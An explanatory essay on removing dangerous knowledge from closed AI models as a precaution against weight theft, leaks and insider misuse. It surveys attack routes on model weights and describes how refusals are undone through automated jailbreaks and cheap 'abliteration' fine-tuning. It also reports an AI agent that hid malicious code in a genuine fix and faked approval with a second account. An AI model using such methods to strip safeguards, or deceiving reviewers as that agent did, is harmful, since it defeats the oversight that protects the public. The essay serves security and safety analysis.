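# Removing dangerous knowledge from closed AI models as insurance against theft, leaks and insider access

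## Closed weights and the case for removing knowledge from them

In AI safety, knowledge removal is any method meant to leave a language model without specific knowledge, such as techniques for making biological weapons. Companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models on their own servers and prevent misuse mainly by training the models to refuse harmful requests, screening inputs and outputs, and deciding who gets an account. These measures depend on the model staying on the server, and most of the protection is lost if someone steals the model, leaks it or abuses it from inside the company. Removal could serve as insurance in these cases, because anyone who obtained the model would not get the removed knowledge with it. Its value depends on how thoroughly a developer can remove the knowledge and how easily someone else can restore it.

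### What weights are, and why having them is having the model

A language model takes in a passage of text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or fragment of a word) is to come next. It produces an answer by repeating this step, adding one token at a time. The computation is mostly multiplication and addition, and the weights are the numbers the program multiplies by. The weights start as random values. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous amount of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The model learns about subjects such as chemistry and French grammar through this process, without anyone typing in the facts, and its knowledge of them is spread across the weights.

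For *Deep Ignorance*, a study of data filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights each on 550 billion tokens. At the usual two bytes per weight, each model is a file of about 14 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The leading commercial models are far larger, but they are also files, and copying a file takes none of the computing that training took. Anyone with the file, a description of the model's architecture and enough suitable processors can run the model in private, without the developer seeing the questions or answers. They can also alter it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small dataset.

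The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send prompts over the internet and receive text. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. The developer cannot recall those copies, and O'Brien and colleagues regard later users' freedom to modify them as the defining difficulty of making such models safe. A stolen closed model presents the same problem, because the developer cannot recall it and the thief can modify it. Most of the evidence about what a thief could do with a closed model therefore comes from experiments on open-weight models.

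### The safeguards in use

The most common safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains a model to decline harmful requests. The knowledge stays in the weights, and a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around the refusal, can bring it out. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran an automated search for such prompts against Yi-34B, an open-weight model. In fewer than 50 steps, the search produced answers to two hazardous questions that the model had refused.

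Classifiers are separate models that the developer runs alongside the main one to screen prompts and answers. They can catch what refusal training misses, but they are not part of the main model's weights. Access controls determine who may use which model and on what terms. For the public, they consist of accounts, identity checks and special tiers for approved researchers. Inside the company, they limit which employees can read or copy the weights.

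In pretraining filtering, the developer deletes text on a hazardous subject from the data before training, so the model never learns from it. O'Brien and colleagues used a program to search for terms that suggest hazardous content. In their stricter version, they dropped every document that contained enough of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining data. A developer who finds a gap in the filter after training must retrain the model or use another method.

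Unlearning changes a finished model so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge. The method of Li and colleagues, which later papers call RMU, trains the model further to distort its internal activity on hazardous text while keeping its activity on harmless text steady. This costs far less than retraining from scratch, but it is unclear whether it removes the knowledge or only suppresses it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a technique that falls between filtering and unlearning. It directs what the model learns from hazardous text into a reserved part of the network, which the developer deletes when training ends.

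### The insurance argument

Set out as premises, the case for removing knowledge from a closed model as a precaution against theft runs as follows.

1. The weights of a closed model may escape the developer's control.
2. When they do, the usual safeguards fail together.
3. Knowledge that is absent from the weights stays absent.
4. Restoring it is costly for at least some of the people who might come to hold the weights.
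5. Removal is therefore worth its price.

The evidence on whether weights could get out comes from past thefts and leaks, and from specialists' opinions about what attackers of different strength could steal.

The safeguards would fail together partly because of where they run. A classifier on the developer's server is not copied with the model file, and neither are the rules about accounts. Refusal training is copied with the model, but researchers have removed it in experiments by fine-tuning. Engineers stack safeguards in the hope that each layer will catch what the others miss, and theft gets past several layers at once. An insider may not need to steal a model, because developers keep "helpful-only" models, trained to follow instructions without refusing, for testing and research. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a post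 from Anthropic, used one to write sample documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The third premise is almost a tautology for knowledge that is really absent, but it is hard to tell whether a model lacks knowledge or just doesn't show it. Cloud and colleagues reserve the term "robust unlearning" for models that lack the internal mechanisms a task requires, as opposed to models that merely perform badly on it. RMU shows why the distinction is needed. Li and colleagues used it to lower Yi-34B's score from 76.3% to 30.9% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that serves as a harmless proxy for bioweapons knowledge. Guessing gives 25%. Simple statistical probes of the model's internal activity also did hardly better than chance, so by both measures the knowledge was gone.

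Fine-tuning gives different results. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture that was half biology, and measured how much biology it needed to match a model with nothing removed. The model treated with RMU after training needed 13 million tokens. One trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without the neighbouring subjects as well needed 92 million. These models had 254 million weights, a tiny fraction of a commercial model's, so the figures may not carry over. The ordering is more believable, since O'Brien and colleagues also found filtering much harder to undo than safeguards added after training.

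A model may still be able to help with dangerous tasks even when the dangerous knowledge is truly absent from its weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered hazardous questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Cloud and colleagues worry that a model might learn enough from general biology alone to help build a weapon, because the subjects overlap so heavily. A developer could filter out general biology too, but the model would then be of little use to biologists.

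The fourth premise depends on the qualifier "at least some". O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text and found substantial resistance to relearning throughout. They concede that this is a small amount of training in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the text to be harder to obtain. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP questions, which cover only a harmless proxy for the dangerous knowledge. An obstacle of that size would stop a lone amateur but hardly delay an intelligence service, which is also likelier to get into a well-defended company. Removal therefore protects best when the weights reach people who could never have stolen them, such as when somebody posts them on a public forum. The relearning experiments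 can't settle the premise without a view of who would hold the weights.

The last step of the argument depends on numbers as well as on the other four steps. A developer has to weigh the drawbacks of removal against the chance of an escape and the harm that removal would then prevent. Early figures suggest the drawbacks are modest, but in some cases the benefits are modest too. Chen and colleagues filtered Anthropic's pretraining data and saw accuracy on hazardous questions fall from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing yields 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance, and they found no significant loss on the ordinary tests they ran. Shilov and colleagues, who refined the idea of a reserved and deletable part of the network, report that their method uses an extra 5 to 6% of training compute. RMU removed introductory virology along with the hazardous material, which would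 make the model less useful to students and doctors.

The risk of theft need not justify filtering by itself, because a developer who filters data to defend against jailbreaks also gets whatever protection this gives against thieves. But removing knowledge prevents harm only while the thief can't download an equally capable open-weight model, and O'Brien and colleagues (2025) estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by six to twelve months.

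### Who has made the argument

The papers that developed these methods mostly do not argue from theft. Li and colleagues come closest. They recommend unlearning to providers of closed models in particular, because "even if they are jailbroken, unlearned models lack the hazardous knowledge" that a malicious user needs. The third premise is the same claim about stolen models. But the attacker Li and colleagues have in mind sends prompts or fine-tunes the model through the developer's own service, and never holds the weights. They also admit that their method does not prevent relearning in open-source models. A thief would have the same access to the weights as a user of an open-source model, which gives grounds to doubt the method as insurance against theft.

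Cloud and colleagues borrow the computer security principle of "least privilege", under which each component of a system gets only the permissions its job requires. They apply it to powerful systems that pursue unintended strategies, such as a factory-planning model that knows enough economics to manipulate market prices, rather than to theft. The principle would extend easily to stolen weights, since security engineers value it for limiting the damage from a component that fails or falls into the wrong hands.

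Chen and colleagues at Anthropic motivate their work by the company's commitment to limit the spread of harmful information by its models, and by the difficulty of removing such information once a model has learned it. They mention that malicious actors might fine-tune a filtered model on harmful data, but they leave this to future work and do not discuss how such people would get the model. Shilov and colleagues justify their method by pointing to determined adversaries who get past refusals and classifiers.

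O'Brien and colleagues wrote about open-weight models, but they also briefly give two arguments for filtering dangerous knowledge out of closed ones. The first is that input classifiers block some attacks but not all, and a model with less dangerous knowledge does less harm when an attack gets through. The second concerns "safety cases", the structured arguments developers have begun to write to show that a system's risk is acceptable. One way to make such a case is to argue that the model is unable to do the harm. If a wide range of tampering, including fine-tuning, fails to bring out a dangerous ability, that is strong evidence that the model lacks the internal mechanisms for it. The developer does this tampering as a test, so the argument does not depend on theft.

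So none of these five works bases its argument mainly on theft. The insurance argument is better understood as combining their claim that a model cannot reveal information it does not contain with the observation that a stolen closed model is an open-weight model for whoever has it.

A developer's reason for removing knowledge affects whether it can safely keep a full version of the model. Li and colleagues propose that developers serve the unlearned model to the public and let approved users, such as virologists, work with the original. Shilov and colleagues count it an advantage of their method that one training run yields two models, one with the dual-use knowledge and one without. Both arrangements make sense against jailbreaks by the general public, who never get access to the full version, but a thief who broke into the developer's machines and had a choice would take the full version.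 O'Brien and colleagues mention an alternative that protects better against theft, in which a filtered model can consult a separate store of dual-use texts when the developer trusts the user. The weights would then be less useful to a bioweapons maker, though the developer would have to guard the store as closely as the weights.

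## How closed weights could get out, and how likely that is

The weights of a closed model could escape the developer's control in at least four ways. A foreign intelligence service could copy them in secret, criminals could steal them for money, somebody could post them on the internet, or an employee could carry them out of the company. Who ends up with the weights matters because removing dangerous knowledge hinders some holders far more than others. A single figure for the chance of "theft" would therefore be of little use in judging the value of removal, even if anyone could calculate it.

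### Who ends up with the weights

If a state secretly stole the weights, its intelligence service would hold them and might share them, most plausibly with the country's armed forces or a favoured domestic AI company. The service would have good reason not to publish them, since that would alert the victim and give the model to the state's other rivals. Few groups would then have the weights, but they would have money, processors and trained scientists.

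A criminal gang that stole the weights could profit by demanding a ransom, selling copies, or using the model for fraud and hacking. The buyer could be anyone able to pay, including a government that would rather buy the weights than steal them. Gangs that steal company documents often publish them when the victim refuses to pay, and a gang with a stolen model might do the same.

In a public leak everybody gets the weights, amateurs included, and each person who downloads the file can pass it on.

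When an employee takes the weights, one person has them at first, and where they go next depends on that person's motive. An ambitious engineer might take them to a new employer, a bribed or blackmailed one would give them to the briber or blackmailer, and an angry or idealistic one might publish them. Employees can also misuse a model without copying it.

### RAND's framework

The vocabulary for discussing weight theft comes largely from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They used these interviews and published sources to compile a list of 38 "attack vectors", distinct methods that would bring an attacker closer to copying the weights.

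Methods of stealing model weights can be sorted into nine categories. Four cover ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, breaking the system that checks permissions, and bypassing that system. The other five are attacks specific to AI software, breaching isolated networks or intercepting signals, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting agents. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems. Some are cheap. One uses a $180 USB cable that gives the attacker full remote control of a device.

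RAND divides attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, money and access behind a single operation. OC1 covers amateurs, and OC2 covers professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort. OC3 covers crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders, up to a senior member of the developer's research team. OC4 is a standard operation by a leading state, comparable to 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million, legal cover and access to intercepted communications. OC5 is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion.

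The security levels SL1 to SL5 correspond to these classes. A system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attacker but not an intelligence service. RAND estimates that the strongest cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Since only a handful of companies train the leading models, such a state could target all of them every year with most of its capacity left over.

For each method, the experts judged how likely a single operation by each class of attacker would be to succeed. RAND published the answers as bands of probability, and these are four of them:

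| Method | OC1: amateurs | OC2: professional hackers, moderate effort | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | OC4: standard state operation | OC5: top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Bribing or recruiting an insider | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
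| Getting an agent hired | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |

On these figures, a crime syndicate could probably bribe someone but would struggle to get its own agent hired. A state that made the operation a top priority could expect to do either.

None of these figures is the probability that an attacker gets the weights. The experts assumed an average technology company with defences at SL1, which a leading AI developer ought to exceed. They also counted a method as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if several steps remained. A theft that takes three independent steps, each with a 70% chance of working, succeeds 34% of the time. Repeated attempts raise the chance of a theft. If twenty independent operations each have a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. The number of operations that states and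 criminals have mounted against AI companies is not public.

The experts agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones. They differed widely on side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a machine's physical emissions, and on whether attackers can readily get large numbers of unknown software flaws. They agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND leaves insiders out of the threats that an SL2 system should withstand, and calls them one of the biggest risks to such a system.

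A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, according to RAND, which makes them slow to steal. Sending one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second and more than nine days at 10, so a developer that caps outgoing traffic has more time to notice a copy in progress. RAND includes hardware-enforced caps, which an intruder cannot switch off remotely, only at security level 4 (SL4) and above. But customers need the model online at all hours, so the developer has to keep copies of the weights on machines connected to the outside world. The experts gave a standard state operation a better than 80% chance of exploiting a less secure copy of sensitive data at an average company.

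RAND's judgements date from 2024, and AI itself may since have made some attacks easier. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with internet access allowed and the usual safeguards off. In ten runs the models acted against real targets. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes the most serious case, in which an AI agent hid malicious code inside a genuine fix for an open-source program and used a second account to fake approval for it. The agent went after the wrong target, but slipping code into software that a company relies on is one of RAND's 38 methods, and RAND's experts gave amateurs at most a 20% chance of doing it.

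### What developers claim to stop

Anthropic protects its most capable Claude models under a standard it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is separate from RAND's similarly named scale. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company first applied the standard to Claude Opus 4, to make the model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal.

The attackers in scope are politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders and states that use novel chains of attack. The version history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, shows that the insider exclusion originally covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (Anthropic, 2026). On 14 May 2025,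 shortly before the standard came into use, the company amended a footnote to exclude every sophisticated insider and every insider working under a state's influence.

Anthropic's policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. ASL-3 excludes these insiders, so it doesn't cover many of the employees best placed to take the weights. Read literally, the definition may also include technicians at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models, though people who have studied the policy disagree about how many outsiders meet it. RAND's OC3 class includes senior researchers with this kind of access, along with crime syndicates and corporate spies. ASL-3 covers the syndicates and spies, but it requires less protection against insiders than SL3 does.

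An attacker outside the standard's scope still has to get past the controls. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans to end permanent access to the weights and to grant temporary access only with a hardware key, a stated reason and another employee's approval. It also planned to plant fake weights that would raise an alarm if an intruder accessed them. By August 2026, according to ai.rud.is, the company listed ten controls, including limits on outgoing bandwidth and a requirement that two people approve access to weights. A lone employee would have to deceive or recruit a colleague to get past the approval requirement. Outsiders can't judge how well the controls work, because Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without saying which.

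In the same August report, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, can currently withstand sophisticated insiders or states that chain together unknown software flaws. Its claim about competitors warrants some caution because it can't inspect their systems. Its admission about its own systems is easier to believe, since a company gains little by admitting that a foreign government could steal from it.

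Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies and it thinks models are improving faster than defences. It also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive as developers close off other ways of getting at a model's abilities, by checking customers' identities more strictly and making it harder to learn from a model's answers.

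Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required it to publish roadmaps with security goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". An April amendment allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. In February and March, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has patched. That monitoring is designed to catch AI models misbehaving, so the test is only indirect evidence of whether somebody could copy the weights.

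American senators have put the same questions to nine companies across the industry, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, in letters released by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) on 30 April. They asked whether the companies can prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, how they manage insider threats, and whether they have a policy of telling the government when they detect a security threat. The letters suggest that the companies' public documents had not settled these points.

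### The known cases

RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The clear case is Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Meta had offered the weights to researchers who applied, and within about a week somebody posted a copy that anyone could download. The arguable case is a model made by the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so neither leak shows that anyone can take weights from a company that keeps them on its own servers. Both do show how quickly a copy spreads once one recipient shares it.

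In March 2024 the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Prosecutors alleged that he had pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, saved it as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year. The case shows that employees will take such risks, but it is poor evidence that they could remove a model the same way, because a few hundred documents are much easier to slip past a company's monitoring than several terabytes of weights.

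In 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, then used Anthropic's models for work outside their assignments. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, nobody took weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. But it learned from an outside tip, after the access had been open for weeks.

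On 30 September 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. Alper's Reuters article on the letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, says there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing model weights. The companies and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to her requests for comment.

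The short list is more reassuring about public leaks than about secret thefts. People would notice a leading closed model on a download site, so if nobody has seen one there, there has almost certainly been no such leak. A gang that demands a ransom reveals the theft at least to the victim, but one that quietly sells a copy may not. A state has strong reasons to keep a theft secret, and the developer may not notice it because copying a file leaves the original in place. RAND reports that most persistent, well-funded intruders go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

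The absence of publicly known thefts by states is weak evidence that none took place if few thefts ever become public. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one covert theft in ten becomes public within two years. If states had carried out three independent thefts, there would still be a 73% chance that none had become public by then. Silence would be only about 1.4 times as likely after no thefts as after three, so it should hardly change the mind of anyone who began with a firm view. If nine thefts in ten became public, all three would stay secret only once in a thousand times, and silence would be nearly conclusive evidence that three thefts had not happened. The disagreement over how much the record should reassure us is therefore a disagreement about this detection rate, which nobody outside the intelligence services is in a good position to know.

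### What can be said about probability

RAND gives no overall probability that somebody will steal a frontier model's weights. It defines its security levels by the attackers a system can "likely thwart", without attaching a number to "likely". In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine the theft of training methods and do not quantify the damage. As an example of the quantitative approach they decided against, they cite a security forecast by Romeo Dean, published in April 2025 as part of the *AI 2027* project. In the project's central scenario, China steals the leading American developer's weights in early 2027, but this is an imagined event and not an estimate of how likely such a theft is.

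Thefts that never become public also make forecasts hard to interpret. A question such as "Will a state steal a leading model's weights before 2028?" needs a public event to settle it, perhaps a company's admission or an indictment, so forecasters have to estimate the chance that a theft both happens and becomes public. If the chance of a theft were 30% and one theft in ten became public in time, the correct forecast would be 3%, a tenth of the actual chance of theft. Surveys of experts avoid this problem, but the people who know most about state operations cannot discuss much of what they know, and RAND found the most disagreement about state attackers.

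The evidence supports a rough ranking of possible thieves better than it supports numerical estimates. A determined state is the most likely to succeed. It can afford the operation many times over, at least one leading developer admits that it could not stop the most capable attackers, and intruders have broken into American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft despite their heavy investment in security. A state's chance of success in any given year depends mostly on how much it wants the weights, which outsiders can only guess. Criminals are less likely to succeed, because standards like ASL-3 are meant to stop them.

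Employees fall somewhere between the two. They start inside the defences, and ASL-3 does not cover those with the most useful access, but requiring two people to approve access makes it considerably harder for one employee to steal the weights alone. A public leak from a developer's own servers has the weakest evidence, because it would be visible and no known case fits. Someone who obtained the weights in any of the other ways could still publish them.

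### Distillation and stolen methods

A rival can copy much of what a closed model can do without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends the model a large number of prompts and trains its own model to imitate the answers. RAND includes this among its 38 methods because it counts mimicry as theft. In 2024, its experts estimated that even a top-priority state operation had only a 40 to 60% chance of succeeding with distillation at an average company. They also marked it as a method that could change very rapidly.

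Distillation is an ordinary technique when a company uses it on its own models or with permission. Two House committee chairmen who opened an investigation in 2026 distinguished this from the distillation that concerned them, which is done through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks or in breach of a company's terms of service, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to a passage quoted in Briefly's *Why AI Companies Are Suddenly Worried About Theft*.

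The resulting joint report (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The chairmen had used strong language about Chinese strategy when they announced the investigation, which is a reason to read their conclusion with some caution. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give more credit to engineering. They attribute the Chinese developer DeepSeek's competitive results with much less computing power at least partly to innovations in its methods, including distillation.

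Unlike theft, distillation leaves the developer's safeguards working, so the rival sees only answers that have passed the refusals and classifiers. If the rival gets around these safeguards, knowledge removal adds a further barrier. But the rival's own model may already know the dangerous material from other data the rival chose to train it on. From Claude or GPT it mostly gains general skills, such as writing code or working through a long task, which knowledge removal deliberately leaves in place.

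To test how much a rival could gain, Anthropic trained other models on real Claude transcripts, with and without a defence that replaces the model's visible reasoning with a shorter paraphrase before the customer sees it. The defence clearly reduced what the other models gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, according to ai.rud.is. In August 2026 the defence protected only one model, Fable 5, and Anthropic called it "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around it. The gap in biology is modest, but it matters more than its size suggests because biology is the subject in which developers have most reason to remove knowledge.

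A thief could also steal the techniques and know-how that make training cheaper or models better, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "algorithmic insights". They cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A company can keep a model's weights, which are one large file, on guarded machines, but an insight can exist in code, meeting notes and dozens of people's heads at once. Participants in their workshop thought some of the most valuable insights could leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, and the experts they consulted rated recruitment, indiscretion and other human failings as highly feasible routes even for amateurs.

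Stolen weights can be used immediately, but stolen training methods are useful only to someone with the processors, data and engineers to train a model, which excludes nearly everyone except governments and large companies. Those few can apply the methods to each new model they train, so the methods stay useful for longer than a single stolen model would. They also choose their own training data. If a rival didn't filter that data, its model would still have the dangerous knowledge, whatever the original developer had removed from its own weights.

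Protecting methods as thoroughly as weights would be expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues foresee isolated facilities, government-style vetting of staff, and restrictions on researchers' travel and conversations as defenses against the most capable states. They expect some companies to protect their weights better than their methods, and consider that reasonable. A state with plenty of computing power might then find the methods easier to steal.

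A single break-in could yield the weights along with the developer's training data and filtering tools, which may be on the same network. A thief could also learn some of the developer's techniques from the weights themselves. A developer that filters its data has to identify the documents to exclude, and a thief who took that list along with the weights would know exactly which texts to train the model on to restore the missing knowledge.

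## Which safeguards stop working when a thief or an insider runs the model

If someone asks a commercial AI model for help producing a known biological weapon, how far the request gets depends on whether the model runs on the developer's service or on a thief's machines.

### One request on the developer's service

The developer first checks the account. An ordinary customer gives little more than contact and payment details, but anyone who wants fewer restrictions must pass a stricter check. Anthropic, for example, offers one model as both Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has more permissive safeguards and is available only to vetted people and organisations. Biologists apply for Mythos through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models. An unvetted customer asking about weapons would therefore be using Fable.

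A classifier then screens the prompt. If it flags the prompt as dangerous, the service can block the request or pass it to a less capable model. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5, the service passed certain questions about biology, chemistry and hacking to Claude Opus 4.8, which can't reason well enough to answer the riskiest ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

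If a harmful prompt gets through to the main model, refusal training should make the model decline, but whether it does can depend on the wording. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies terrorists' use of technology, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Its account of the pilot, *Guardrails Under Test*, reports that compliance rose from 17% to 42% when testers presented a request as research instead of stating a harmful purpose.

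If the model starts to answer, another classifier screens the text and can cut it off. The developer also keeps records, looks for patterns of misuse and closes accounts. Anthropic has banned and reported accounts that used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Making such a weapon takes many steps, so a user who gets one answer past the classifiers has to keep getting answers past them without attracting attention. When a new jailbreak works, the developer can adjust the classifiers or withdraw the model.

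### The same request on a thief's machines

A thief who has loaded the weights onto other processors can type in the same request. There is no account to check, because the thief controls the machines. The classifiers are missing unless the thief copied them too, and even then the thief can leave them off. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls external filters of this kind trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

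Monitoring fails for the same reason. Any record of the conversation is on the thief's own disk, and the developer has no account to close. The developer also cannot repair or withdraw the stolen copy. In April 2025 OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update had made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

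A thief running a stolen model on their own machines would be free of the provider's safeguards. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, needed the same freedom for a legitimate purpose in July 2026. After AI agents broke into its systems, its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they ran on their own machines, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*.

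Refusal training is the exception because it is part of the weights, so a stolen model may still decline the request. But a thief can run a program that tries jailbreaks for weeks, while someone who keeps trying them on the developer's service risks losing their account. The jailbreaks the thief finds may also work on the developer's service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones, and a stolen copy would match the closed model more closely than an open-weight model does. A theft could therefore make refusal training less effective against customers who never see the weights, although they would still have to get past the developer's classifiers.

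### What it costs to undo refusal training

A thief doesn't need to search for jailbreaks, because altering the weights can stop the model from refusing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one experiment that undid the safety training of an older model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 in computing, and another that needed only about a hundred training examples. The price has since fallen. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026), weakening refusals cost about $9 for gpt-oss-120b and about $25 for Google's gemma-4-31b-it.

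*Guardrails Under Test* reports that people have stripped the refusals from large open-weight models within days of release, and that someone has done the same to Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. Many users of open models don't have to do this themselves. CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the usual word for a model edited in this way.

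Developers know about these edits, but newer models did not consistently resist them better than older ones in Young's *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026). Young used automated software to edit five pairs of older and newer open-weight models, then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each model still refused. With one family of methods, the newer model of a pair refused from 1 percentage point less to 37 points more than the older one. With another method, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more. The results sometimes depended on the questions too. Google's newer Gemma model appeared more resistant only because it kept refusing requests for malicious code, and on the public test sets the older one appeared more resistant.

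Even the largest increase gives a developer little reassurance. The software had only 100 attempts at each edit, and a thief who had spent months stealing the weights could make more than that. Young says his measurements describe resistance within that limit, not the difficulty for an attacker who makes more attempts. An automatic judge also decided what counted as a refusal, and nobody has compared its decisions on edited models with human judgement.

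Removing refusals can damage a model's abilities, but a skilled team can keep the damage small. When OpenAI tested the worst that somebody could do with its gpt-oss models, it cut refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0% while maintaining performance on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) attributes this to further training with only mild adjustment of the settings. Edits that take less compute are less dependable. Young found that the quick measure his software used to limit damage did not reliably keep the loss of ability small. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused, or did worse than it should have, on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks.

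A model that complies may still do the task badly. Young cites an experiment in which an edit raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47% but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. The edit mostly gave users access to abilities the model already had, whereas removing knowledge would reduce those abilities.

None of these experiments used a stolen closed model, and the cost for one is unknown, though it would probably be higher for a larger model. Even at a thousand times the $9 spent on gpt-oss-120b, it would be $9,000, far less than the $10 million that RAND allows for a standard state operation. Developers can try to make the weights resist further training, but *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) finds no known method that definitively prevents such training.

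### What still binds an insider

An employee who copies the weights is in the same position as any other thief. But if an employee misuses the model on the company's machines, the company knows who works there and controls the systems they use, so it can record their prompts, revoke their access and call the police. Fear of being caught may deter an insider even when no classifier would block the request.

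These controls work only if the company applies them to the versions its staff use. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admitted that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated people it worries about. The internal setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, according to The Next Web. Two safeguards meant to back each other up failed together without any theft. Anthropic could turn them back on, but it could not have done so on a thief's machines.

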